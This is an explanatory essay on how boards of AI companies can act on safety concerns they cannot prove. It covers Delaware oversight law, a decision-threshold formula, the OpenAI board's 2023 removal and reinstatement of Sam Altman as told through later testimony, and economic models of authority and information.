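# How boards of AI companies can act on safety concerns that are hard to put into words

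## What a board can do, and why some safety concerns are hard to state

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have boards of directors that hold final authority over the company and choose its chief executive. Because these companies' systems could do serious harm, directors oversee safety as well as money. Sometimes a director comes to believe that a product is unsafe, or that the chief executive cannot be trusted on safety, but has no single fact that proves it. A hard-to-state concern like this may rest on a pattern of events, distrust of a person or an expert's judgement. In the best-known case, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned five days later.

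Informed people disagree about what directors should do when a safety concern is hard to put into words. Directors may remove a good leader or delay a useful product over a mistaken worry, but if they wait for proof, it may come only after the harm has happened.

### The board and its powers

Management, led by the chief executive, runs a company day to day and settles most questions without the directors hearing about them. The board supervises management, but directors meet only periodically, many have their main job elsewhere, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they supervise.

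Many US companies are incorporated in Delaware, even if they operate elsewhere. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, a law-school text, puts the share at two-thirds of publicly traded companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. It can therefore ask management for documents, test results and explanations. It can also commission an outside inquiry, and the statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care. The board can delay a decision, for instance by requiring its approval before a product release, and it can appoint and remove the chief executive. It may also delegate work to a committee of directors, which can then use the board's full authority for most purposes.

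A single director has very little of this power alone. The board acts by majority vote at a meeting, unless the company's rules require more, and it can act without a meeting only if every director consents. If the chief executive is also a director and won't consent to being removed, the other directors have to call a meeting to do it. So a worried director has to persuade other directors, who may not have seen the same things, before anyone needs to convince a court or the public.

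Under the statute, the company's bylaws or the board set the terms on which executives hold office. The statute does not list grounds for dismissing them. Removal at will requires no stated reason. A for-cause clause lists the grounds on which someone can lose a post, or lose it without severance pay. Even with such a clause, a board may be free to dismiss its chief executive at any time but still owe a large payment unless one of the listed grounds applies. Shareholders can normally vote directors out with or without cause, but if directors serve staggered terms, the default is removal for cause only.

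### Two Delaware rules: business judgment and oversight

Delaware courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors decided properly if most of them had no conflict of interest and they acted in good faith and with due care. The rule covers decisions to hire and fire executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own explanation of it. It protects directors even if their decision later looks unwise.

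Judges find that directors failed to take due care only if they were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful director would do. Judges look at how the board reached its decision, including how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. So directors who cannot prove a safety concern can still show that they examined it carefully.

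In April 2026 the rule protected a dismissal based largely on judgements of character. The board of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain, had suspended and then fired its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas. According to *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court’s backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held after a trial that three directors had rationally seen a threat to the company in Demoulas's "longstanding resistance to board oversight, imperious manner" and refusal to compromise with his sisters. The case was a family dispute unrelated to safety, and board minutes can partly document resistance to oversight. But an imperious manner is a very subjective ground for dismissal, and the court did not fault the directors for relying on it.

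A separate line of cases deals with boards that do too little. It is named after Caremark, a health-care company whose shareholders sued its directors in the 1990s over employees' illegal payments for patient referrals. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) set out for the Delaware Supreme Court the two ways directors can fail in their duty of oversight. They can utterly fail to set up any system that reports risks to them, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, which makes the claim very hard to win. The bank in *Stone v. Ritter* had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but its directors still won because the bank had a reporting system.

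In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) let a shareholder suit go forward against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, management had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, on top of years of inspection reports about dripping condensation and uncovered ingredients. The board's minutes recorded none of this, though the directors did hear that year that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They had no committee for food safety and no regular time set aside to discuss it. Strine held that a board must at least try to monitor a risk that is "mission critical" to the company. The ruling came before any trial, so the facts in the complaint were still allegations. The trial ended only in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the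 directors as highly probable.

Once a board has a reporting system, the argument is about "red flags", the warnings that oblige directors to respond. The most recent full treatment is Zurn (2026), *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's shareholders sued after a door plug missing four bolts blew out of an airliner in January 2024. They filled ninety-five pages with reports the board had received over three years, on inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft and other problems, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn dismissed the suit, adopting a line from Boeing's brief that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." A red flag has to put directors on notice that the company is breaking the law or heading for a particular disaster, and general risks do not qualify.

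One item in those ninety-five pages shows how demanding the test is. Boeing workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. According to the board's 2023 compliance report, the rate of these errors had been steady since 2021, and the remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn classed this as a problem that management was working on, and which therefore did not require the board to act.

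A red flag is thus usually something that a person can name, such as a positive laboratory test or a notice from a regulator. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support…* (2026) recounts that the court let claims against the directors and officers of eXp World Holdings proceed because the warnings of sexual misconduct were clear. Hard-to-state concerns are mostly less clear than that. Many worries about AI face a further obstacle, because Delaware judges separate legal risk from business risk. Directors have no discretion to let the company break the law, but they have a great deal over business risk, and releasing a model that might prove dangerous will often be lawful. We can only guess for now how the courts would treat such a case, since *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis,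 2026) noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

Together, the two rules leave a board nearly free to act or not. Courts will probably protect directors who dismiss a chief executive out of honest and carefully considered distrust, but directors who feel the same distrust and do nothing will probably not be liable either. The law settles little about what directors ought to do, so they need some other way to decide.

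### Why some concerns resist proof

Economists who study lending and corporate finance distinguish hard from soft information. *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) defines hard information as quantitative, easy to store and independent of the person who collected it. The related property that matters most to a board is whether outsiders can check the information. In this sense, hard information is what a shareholder or a court can verify, such as a test score, a signed contract or an email. Soft information is what its holder cannot prove to others, such as a judgement that someone is dishonest or out of their depth.

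Soft evidence can be strong. A director who has worked with an executive for ten years may judge that person's candour better than any audit could, yet have no record to hand over. Soft evidence can also become somewhat harder, as when someone hears a remark in a corridor and writes it down that evening with the date.

Hard-to-state concerns come in at least four kinds, and each resists proof for its own reason. The examples are invented.

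Some concerns arise from many small incidents. Over eight months, for example, an AI company might drop one safety test to save time, tell the board of a data leak three weeks late, lose two safety researchers and publish a description of its model that omits a known fault. Management has a plausible explanation each time. A director who considers the incidents together sees a company cutting corners, but can offer only four minor items when colleagues ask for evidence. The director's inference is soft information, even though the incidents behind it are hard information. Boeing's shareholders faced a version of this difficulty, though they also had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith, which a board does not need to show when it decides what to do.

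Distrust of the person who supplies the information works differently, because it makes every reassuring report that came through that person less credible. A chief executive tells one director that outside testers were happy with a new model. Another director later learns from a tester that the team had asked for two more weeks. The chief executive calls it a misunderstanding, and perhaps it was. After the third misunderstanding, the directors no longer believe what they hear. The original Caremark decision, which Holland quotes, allows directors to assume that employees are honest "absent grounds to suspect deception". That phrase doesn't specify how firm the grounds must be, which the directors in this example would want to know.

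A third source is unease that an expert cannot support with an argument. An engineer who has supervised thirty training runs tells the board that the newest model's answers in testing seem rehearsed. Every score is within limits. When the directors press her, she can say only that she has not seen this before and would not release the model. Most of the directors cannot assess the technical point, so they end up judging her by how often she has raised an alarm before and how often she was right.

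Finally, a concern can be hard to state because the system has no precedent. For example, a company might plan to let a new model run its data centres overnight without supervision. The model has passed every test, but the staff wrote those tests for weaker models that did other work, and there is no accident record from which to estimate a failure rate. The evidence that would settle the matter does not exist yet, and the most direct way to produce it is to run the system.

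More paperwork helps with some of these concerns much more than others. A dated list of small incidents can give outsiders a case to examine, and direct contact with the testers can confirm or dispel distrust of a chief executive. Neither helps much with the engineer's unease or the unattended data centre.

### When a concern justifies a step

A board can err by acting on a concern that turns out to be unfounded (a false positive) or by failing to act on one that was sound (a false negative). A single false negative can be bad luck, but paralysis is a lasting failure to act because no concern ever meets the board's standard of proof, and it will continue until the board changes that standard.

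Because both errors do harm, the sensible standard depends on how bad each would be. Let p be the probability that the concern is sound. Let B be the benefit of taking a given step if the concern is sound, and C the cost of taking it if the concern is not, both in comparison with leaving things as they are. The step is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

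Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the terms in p to the left gives p × (B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C)

The quantity on the right is the action threshold: the probability above which the step is worth taking.

Suppose a board is considering delaying a model's release by a month for further tests. If the model is fine, the delay costs $10 million. If the model has the fault the directors fear, the delay prevents harm that would cost $90 million more than the delay itself. The board should therefore delay if the probability of the fault is above 10 / (90 + 10), or 10%. At 20%, the expected benefit of delaying is $18 million and the expected cost is $8 million, so the board should delay. At 5%, the expected benefit is $4.5 million and the expected cost is $9.5 million, so it should not.

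The threshold depends on the step as well as the concern. If dismissing the chief executive over the same concern would do as much harm when the concern is unfounded as good when it is sound, the threshold for dismissal is 50%. Directors who think the concern is 20% likely to be sound then have reason to delay the release but not yet to dismiss the chief executive. B also includes only the harm that the step can be expected to prevent. If the extra month of testing has only an even chance of catching the fault, that harm falls from $100 million to $50 million. The delay still costs $10 million, so B falls to $40 million and the threshold rises to 10 / (40 + 10), or 20%.

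By the same arithmetic, a board that demands 95% certainty before it acts is assuming that a mistaken step would do nineteen times as much harm as a justified one would do good. That may be right for some steps, but a board that held every step to this standard would rarely act.

Doctors have used this reasoning for half a century. Pauker and Kassirer (1975) worked out a threshold of this kind for treating a patient who might have a disease, and recommended it partly as a way to handle "soft" clinical data. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added a second threshold. Between the two, the doctor should test before treating. A board's equivalent of the test is an inquiry, which takes time and may alert the person it concerns.

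Directors still have to estimate the formula's inputs. When a concern is hard to state, p is a rough judgement, and two careful directors can differ widely on it. Writing the numbers down at least shows whether they disagree about how likely the danger is or about how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the board sets a low threshold, such as 10%, and the directors' probabilities are accurate, nine in ten of the concerns that only just reach it will turn out to be unfounded. The board will then have to defend each decision to act to people who know the concern was unfounded.

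## OpenAI's removal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in 2023

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They had stopped believing what he told them, though none has named a single act that would have justified the decision by itself. Nearly everyone in the debate over hard-to-state concerns cites this case. It is also the best documented case, because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, and Altman, three of the four directors and several executives testified under oath.

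### The directors and their doubts

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, which built and sold its products. (OpenAI revised this structure in 2025.) A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors were responsible for its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, benefits humanity. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the for-profit company but had no seat on the board.

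Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). After three directors left during 2023 for unrelated reasons, the board had six members, and four votes were enough to remove Altman.

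The independent directors had their own doubts about Altman. Toner described hers on a podcast in May 2024, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* reproduces and examines her remarks. She said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Altman did not tell the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a possible example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors also did not hear from Altman about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India before the committee had approved it.

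Toner said the board did nothing for so long because Altman could always offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" (Fortune, 2024).

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman then tried to have her removed from the board. According to press reports, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and when they asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". Sutskever thought it close to improper for a director to publish such a paper. He testified that he discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Within weeks he was working with Toner to remove Altman.

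### The 52-page memo

According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner said the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. Much of what Sutskever knew came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Her complaints predated his memo, and Altman had apparently already seen some of them. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a September 2022 document in which Murati told Altman that constant panic over projects and goals "generates chaos and churn". She also asked him to bring his worries directly to her so that she would not hear them from others.

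After Sutskever spoke with the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever put them into a 52-page memo and sent it to the three directors in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a second memo, about Brockman, which has not become public.

The first page of the Altman memo alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman undermined his executives and set them against one another. As examples, the later sections alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about a lawyer's opinion on a safety review, played her off against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and subtly retaliated after Murati gave him critical feedback. They also alleged that he had neither accepted nor rejected a demand by Amodei's brother Dario to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that he had told Sutskever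 and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Of the examples the lawyers went through, only the last was clearly something Sutskever had seen himself. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He also wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once led, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. In the memo, he named several colleagues as people who could confirm particular episodes or whom the directors might want to talk to. He spoke to none of those he was asked about because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He did not know whether the directors had followed up.

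Sutskever testified that he had "fully believed" Murati. When asked whether relying on her was a mistake, he said that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He did not say that anything she told him had turned out to be false.

Much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo was second-hand, but the directors did not depend on him for Murati's own account of what Altman had said to her. Toner says that in October two executives, whom press reports identify as Murati and Sutskever, told the directors about their experiences with Altman and sent documents. The memo's main weakness was that so much of it came from Murati. If she had misread Altman, or had shown only the messages that suited her, most of the examples would have been wrong.

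Nobody raised any of this with Altman. Sutskever's reason was that Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions "disappear". Toner similarly said that all four directors expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board once he had an inkling of its plans. The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November OpenAI announced the board's decision to remove Altman and named Murati interim chief executive. Murati had learned of the decision only the evening before. The directors had not given Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, any notice. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

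In a memo that leaked on Saturday, Lightcap told staff that the board had not acted because of any malfeasance. That weekend OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Investors and venture capitalists condemned the board, and Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, called its members "misbehaving children".

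The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The directors were considering a merger a day or two after the dismissal, which suggests that they had no settled plan for who would run the company.

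On Sunday the directors negotiated over Altman's possible return while publicly standing by their decision. Murati texted Nadella that she was not signing the board's new statement. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she answered. She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision.

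On Monday, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Staff then sent the directors a letter threatening to accept. "Despite many requests for specific facts for your allegations," they wrote, the board had never provided written evidence. Murati signed first, and more than 750 people, about 95% of the workforce, eventually signed. Sutskever was among them, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He has since testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, and that he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

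On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a software executive whom the staff letter had suggested, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman returned without a seat on the board.

People disagree about how much the employees' letter reveals about Altman. Toner said employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the company's collapse. She said many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale or loved their team, and some feared retaliation if he returned and they had not signed. Employees surely had these motives, which make the letter modest evidence about Altman's honesty but don't explain why the directors were so unprepared for it.

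### The reasons the directors and others gave

Over the next two and a half years, several people explained the dismissal. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, published the week of the dismissal, quotes the first announcement, the leaked memo, and a person familiar with the board's thinking.

| When | Who | Reason given | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The board | Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" | Axios |
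| 18 November 2023 | Lightcap, to staff | A breakdown in communication; no malfeasance, and nothing to do with finances, safety or security | Axios |
| 19 November 2023 | The board | His lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company | Field |
| 20 November 2023 | Shear | Not any specific disagreement on safety | Shear's public post |
| May 2024 | Toner | Years of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" | *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* |
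| May 2026 | Toner, in court | "A pattern of behavior" in his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" | Ortutay and O'Brien |

The directors' own statements are consistent with one another, but most of the detail came at least six months too late to affect the outcome. Lightcap and Shear, who ruled out other causes, had not taken part in the decision to remove Altman.

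It is harder to say whether the dismissal was about safety. No director has claimed that a particular product was dangerous, but OpenAI had no settled way to test whether a model was safe. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the methods of the company's internal review board had grown "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Directors in that position depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them. The person who spoke to Axios said that the board saw developing AI safely as its main job and felt it could not do that job unless it could trust Altman. McCauley spoke in court of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. Shear could therefore truthfully deny that there was a specific disagreement about safety, even though safety was part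 of why the distrust mattered.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but has not published the full report.

WilmerHale found that the board's announcement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. The dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It was more critical of the process. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting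 Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

Both sides can cite this summary. "Did not mandate" most naturally means that the board was not obliged to remove Altman, though it may have had good reasons to. OpenAI did not state in the summary whether the directors were right to distrust him or whether he lied to them. Toner and McCauley later complained that OpenAI had given few specifics and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. Their complaint was fair, though staff had earlier made a similar one about the board, when both were directors.

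Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo had all the findings, and the board unanimously expressed confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat. This counts in his favour, since they presumably would have acted on proof of serious dishonesty. But they were deciding in March 2024 whether to dismiss him again, and they remembered that the company had nearly collapsed the first time. They could have concluded that he should stay even if they thought some of the old board's complaints were justified.

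### What the trial added

In his suit over money and control, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich insiders. His lawyers called the former directors and executives as witnesses to show that Altman was untrustworthy.

Murati gave the most specific new evidence. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviewed models before release. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she replied "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

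Sutskever's memo evidently describes the same incident, in which Altman allegedly misreported the opinion of a lawyer, Jason Kwon, about the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever knew of it only from Murati, and he conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is stronger evidence, since Altman made the statement to her and she has now described it under oath, but it doesn't rule out that Altman had misunderstood Kwon.

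Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert on nonprofit governance. He was asked about a hypothetical in which Altman released the model with no safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony supports only the part about the false statement. Schizer's point about honesty would hold even if the model had been reviewed, as long as Altman knew that what he said was false.

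Murati also testified that Altman set executives against one another and undermined her. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner remembered Murati and Sutskever saying in October 2023 that Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, and Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Murati may have decided that losing Altman would be worse than keeping him, despite her distrust. But the directors appear to have taken her complaints as support for a dismissal that she was not prepared to defend.

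Several witnesses had interests in the outcome. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever also still has a financial stake in OpenAI, which gave him some reason to protect it. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling it. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

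Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was dismissed without a ruling by judge or jury on whether Altman had misled his board. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that they applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, PBS reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

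### Altman's replies and the criticism of Toner's account

Altman has consistently denied the central charge. In May 2024 he said that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said that OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. In court he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he admitted to "misunderstandings" with the directors and criticised how they had handled his removal, but said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

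The most careful published criticism of Toner is the 2024 evaluation of her podcast interview. It accepts that the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter but notes that no published rule required Altman to mention it. On the Startup Fund, it repeats OpenAI's explanation that the fund was in Altman's name temporarily, for convenience, and that he had no financial interest in it. It finds public statements by Altman that he had no equity in OpenAI, but none that he had no financial interest in the company. It treats the claim about safety processes as potentially serious but lacking detail, and the claim that Altman lied to get Toner off the board as unproven. It rejects her statement that Y Combinator had fired him. Graham had written that he and his colleagues only asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and that they would have been happy for him to stay.

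Later evidence has weakened some of these objections more than others. The point about ChatGPT still holds, although Zilis's testimony suggests that Toner was not the only director who minded. Altman confirmed at the trial that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports, so "no equity" was incomplete. In 2024 the evaluation could also cite a denial by Sutskever's lawyer that Sutskever had ever approached the board, but Sutskever's own testimony has since contradicted it. The criticism about Y Combinator is strong. Graham had openly taken Altman's side, but he was in a position to know, and the claim in Sutskever's memo had passed through two people before it reached Sutskever.

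The evaluation's more general objection is that a journalist could find five employees at almost any large company willing to call the chief executive manipulative or frightening, so outsiders should give such claims almost no weight unless specific evidence or a credible named witness supports them. This is sensible for outsiders, but it applies less well to the directors, who had dealt with Altman themselves for years and knew who was complaining.

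### Weak evidence, weak explanation or weak preparation

The dismissal may have failed because the directors' evidence was too weak, because they explained themselves badly, or because they had not prepared. These problems need different remedies, but people who cite the case often don't distinguish between them.

The record only partly supports the criticism that the directors' evidence was weak. They had their own experience of Altman, two senior executives who described the same traits, and a large file of messages, but they had checked little of this with anyone else. They could have asked Kwon one question about the safety review and Lightcap one about Y Combinator, although each conversation would have raised the risk that Altman heard of it. Later testimony has strengthened some of the examples, and Graham's account of Y Combinator has weakened one. Whether the evidence was wrong remains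 unknown.

The board's public explanation was clearly weak. The directors had 52 pages of examples but gave the public only a few sentences, so staff and investors first guessed at a scandal and then concluded that there was none. Sharing the examples would have been seriously difficult because most of them would have pointed to Murati, who was by then the interim chief executive and who, Toner testified, "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. More detail also might not have been enough, since Murati heard the full reasons that weekend and still signed the letter.

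The evidence for weak preparation is the strongest, because people on both sides agree on it. WilmerHale found that the directors had rushed and had not foreseen the instability that followed. Sutskever, who voted with them, called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". According to Axios's source, the directors expected an outside campaign against them but not near-unanimous opposition from employees. They appointed an interim leader without first securing her support, then replaced her within two days. They had no plan for dealing with Microsoft, which could offer every employee another job. They were unprepared partly because they kept the vote secret, believing that Altman would block it if he learned of it. Secrecy helped them complete the vote but prevented them from finding out how little support they had.

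The action threshold depends on how much good a step does if the concern is sound, and a dismissal that lasts five days does almost none. As that benefit approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%. Even directors who were nearly certain that they could not trust Altman would therefore have had poor grounds for dismissing him in a way that was likely to be reversed.

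## The view that boards should act on judgement they cannot prove

The directors who removed Altman acted largely on a shared distrust that they could not prove to anyone else. Toner called this "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board", according to Fortune. McCauley testified that the board was also hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" his dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice reported. People who defend the dismissal on these grounds believe that directors may remove a chief executive on soft information alone.

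Few writers hold this view in its pure form. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, argues that any responsible board would have removed Altman, but he relies heavily on specific lies Altman allegedly told. The best general arguments for the view come from economists and essayists who were mostly writing about other subjects.

### Why a demand for proof favours the chief executive

A chief executive usually sets the agenda for board meetings and decides which documents the directors receive. Directors can ask for more, but they have to know what to ask for, and the executives who could tell them depend on the chief executive for their jobs. If the chief executive is the problem, he or she therefore controls most of the evidence.

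The incidents that do reach the board usually have innocent explanations, and many of them are true. A board that judges each incident separately will accept each explanation and ignore the earlier incidents when the next one occurs. The essay *Thresholding* (Sabien, 2024) describes how a troublemaker could exploit this. He does something objectionable but defensible, waits for the complaints to stop and does it again. He contests every complaint until complaining is no longer worth the effort, then cites the times he was cleared as evidence that people are persecuting him. He also treats some people well, so those who compare notes cannot agree on what he is like. Sabien was writing about groups and subcultures, but directors who each see a different side of a chief executive have the same difficulty.

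A board that demands proof will therefore act against an executive who misleads it clumsily and leaves emails behind, but not against one who does it skilfully, who is more dangerous. In an ordinary business the accounts eventually expose a bad leader, but at an AI company the first firm proof that the chief executive had misled the board about safety might be an accident.

This is a good argument against treating a lack of proof as a sign of innocence, but directors still need some positive reason for their distrust. An honest chief executive also leaves no proof of dishonesty, and a careless one can cause the same series of small incidents as a deceitful one.

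### Why directors who cannot act stop looking

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a reason to doubt that directors would keep investigating until they had proof. This matters because directors who accept the argument so far might still prefer a strict rule, on the ground that they can always do so. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It models a principal and an agent, and one of its examples is a board and its management.

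The board and management must choose among several projects, and at first neither knows which are good. Each can spend effort finding out. If the board learns enough, it picks the project it likes best. If only management learns enough, it proposes its own favourite, and the board approves it because choosing blindly would probably be worse. Management then has real authority, even though the board could have refused.

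Let E be the probability that the board becomes informed and e the probability that management does. Let B be the board's gain from its own favourite project, and α (between 0 and 1) the fraction of B that it can expect from management's favourite. If the board has the final say, its expected gain, before subtracting the cost of its effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If the board has handed the final say to management, its expected gain is

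e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B

In the second case, the board's knowledge helps only when management has learned nothing. A small increase in E is worth (1 − αe) × B per unit in the first case and (1 − e) × B in the second. Suppose that management is informed 80% of the time (e = 0.8) and that its favourite project gives the board half of B (α = 0.5). The two values are then 0.6B and 0.2B, so a board that can act on what it learns gains three times as much from a small increase in E. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who gives up formal authority ends up less informed.

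Applying this to proof goes beyond their argument. A board that may act only on provable grounds keeps its formal authority but cannot use it where the evidence is soft. Suppose a director suspects that managers are silencing the safety team. She could spend three weekends talking to engineers, but she would mostly learn impressions. If the board cannot act on impressions, she has less reason to go, and if she doesn't go, she will also miss any hard evidence the engineers might have shown her.

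The same model shows two risks for boards that intervene freely. The first is that managers put less effort into finding good projects when the board is likely to overrule them. This matters less when the concern is dishonesty, because Aghion and Tirole set aside cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checks improve behaviour. The second risk is harder to answer. If their interests differ enough, a manager whom the board can overrule does better by withholding information that would help it investigate. A chief executive who knows that the directors may dismiss him on an impression therefore has reason to let them see less.

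### What gets lost on the way up

Much of the soft information about an AI company's safety starts with staff several levels below the board. Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, explains why it may never reach the board. His example is a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who believes that the owner of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking. If the officer runs his own small bank, he can lend on that belief. In a large bank, someone above him may send the money to Tulsa instead, and he cannot document what he knows. Since he may never use such knowledge, he gathers less of it.

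Hard information has the opposite effect. A manager who can prove that his unit has good prospects will get more money for it, so he may do more research in a large bank than he would as his own boss. Stein differs here from Aghion and Tirole, in whose model a lack of authority discourages people from gathering either kind of information. He adds that if staff can turn soft information into hard information by writing reports, they will write too many reports and gather too little of the information that reports cannot convey. His theory fits the finding that large banks cut lending to small businesses after they buy small banks, though mergers could reduce this lending for other reasons too.

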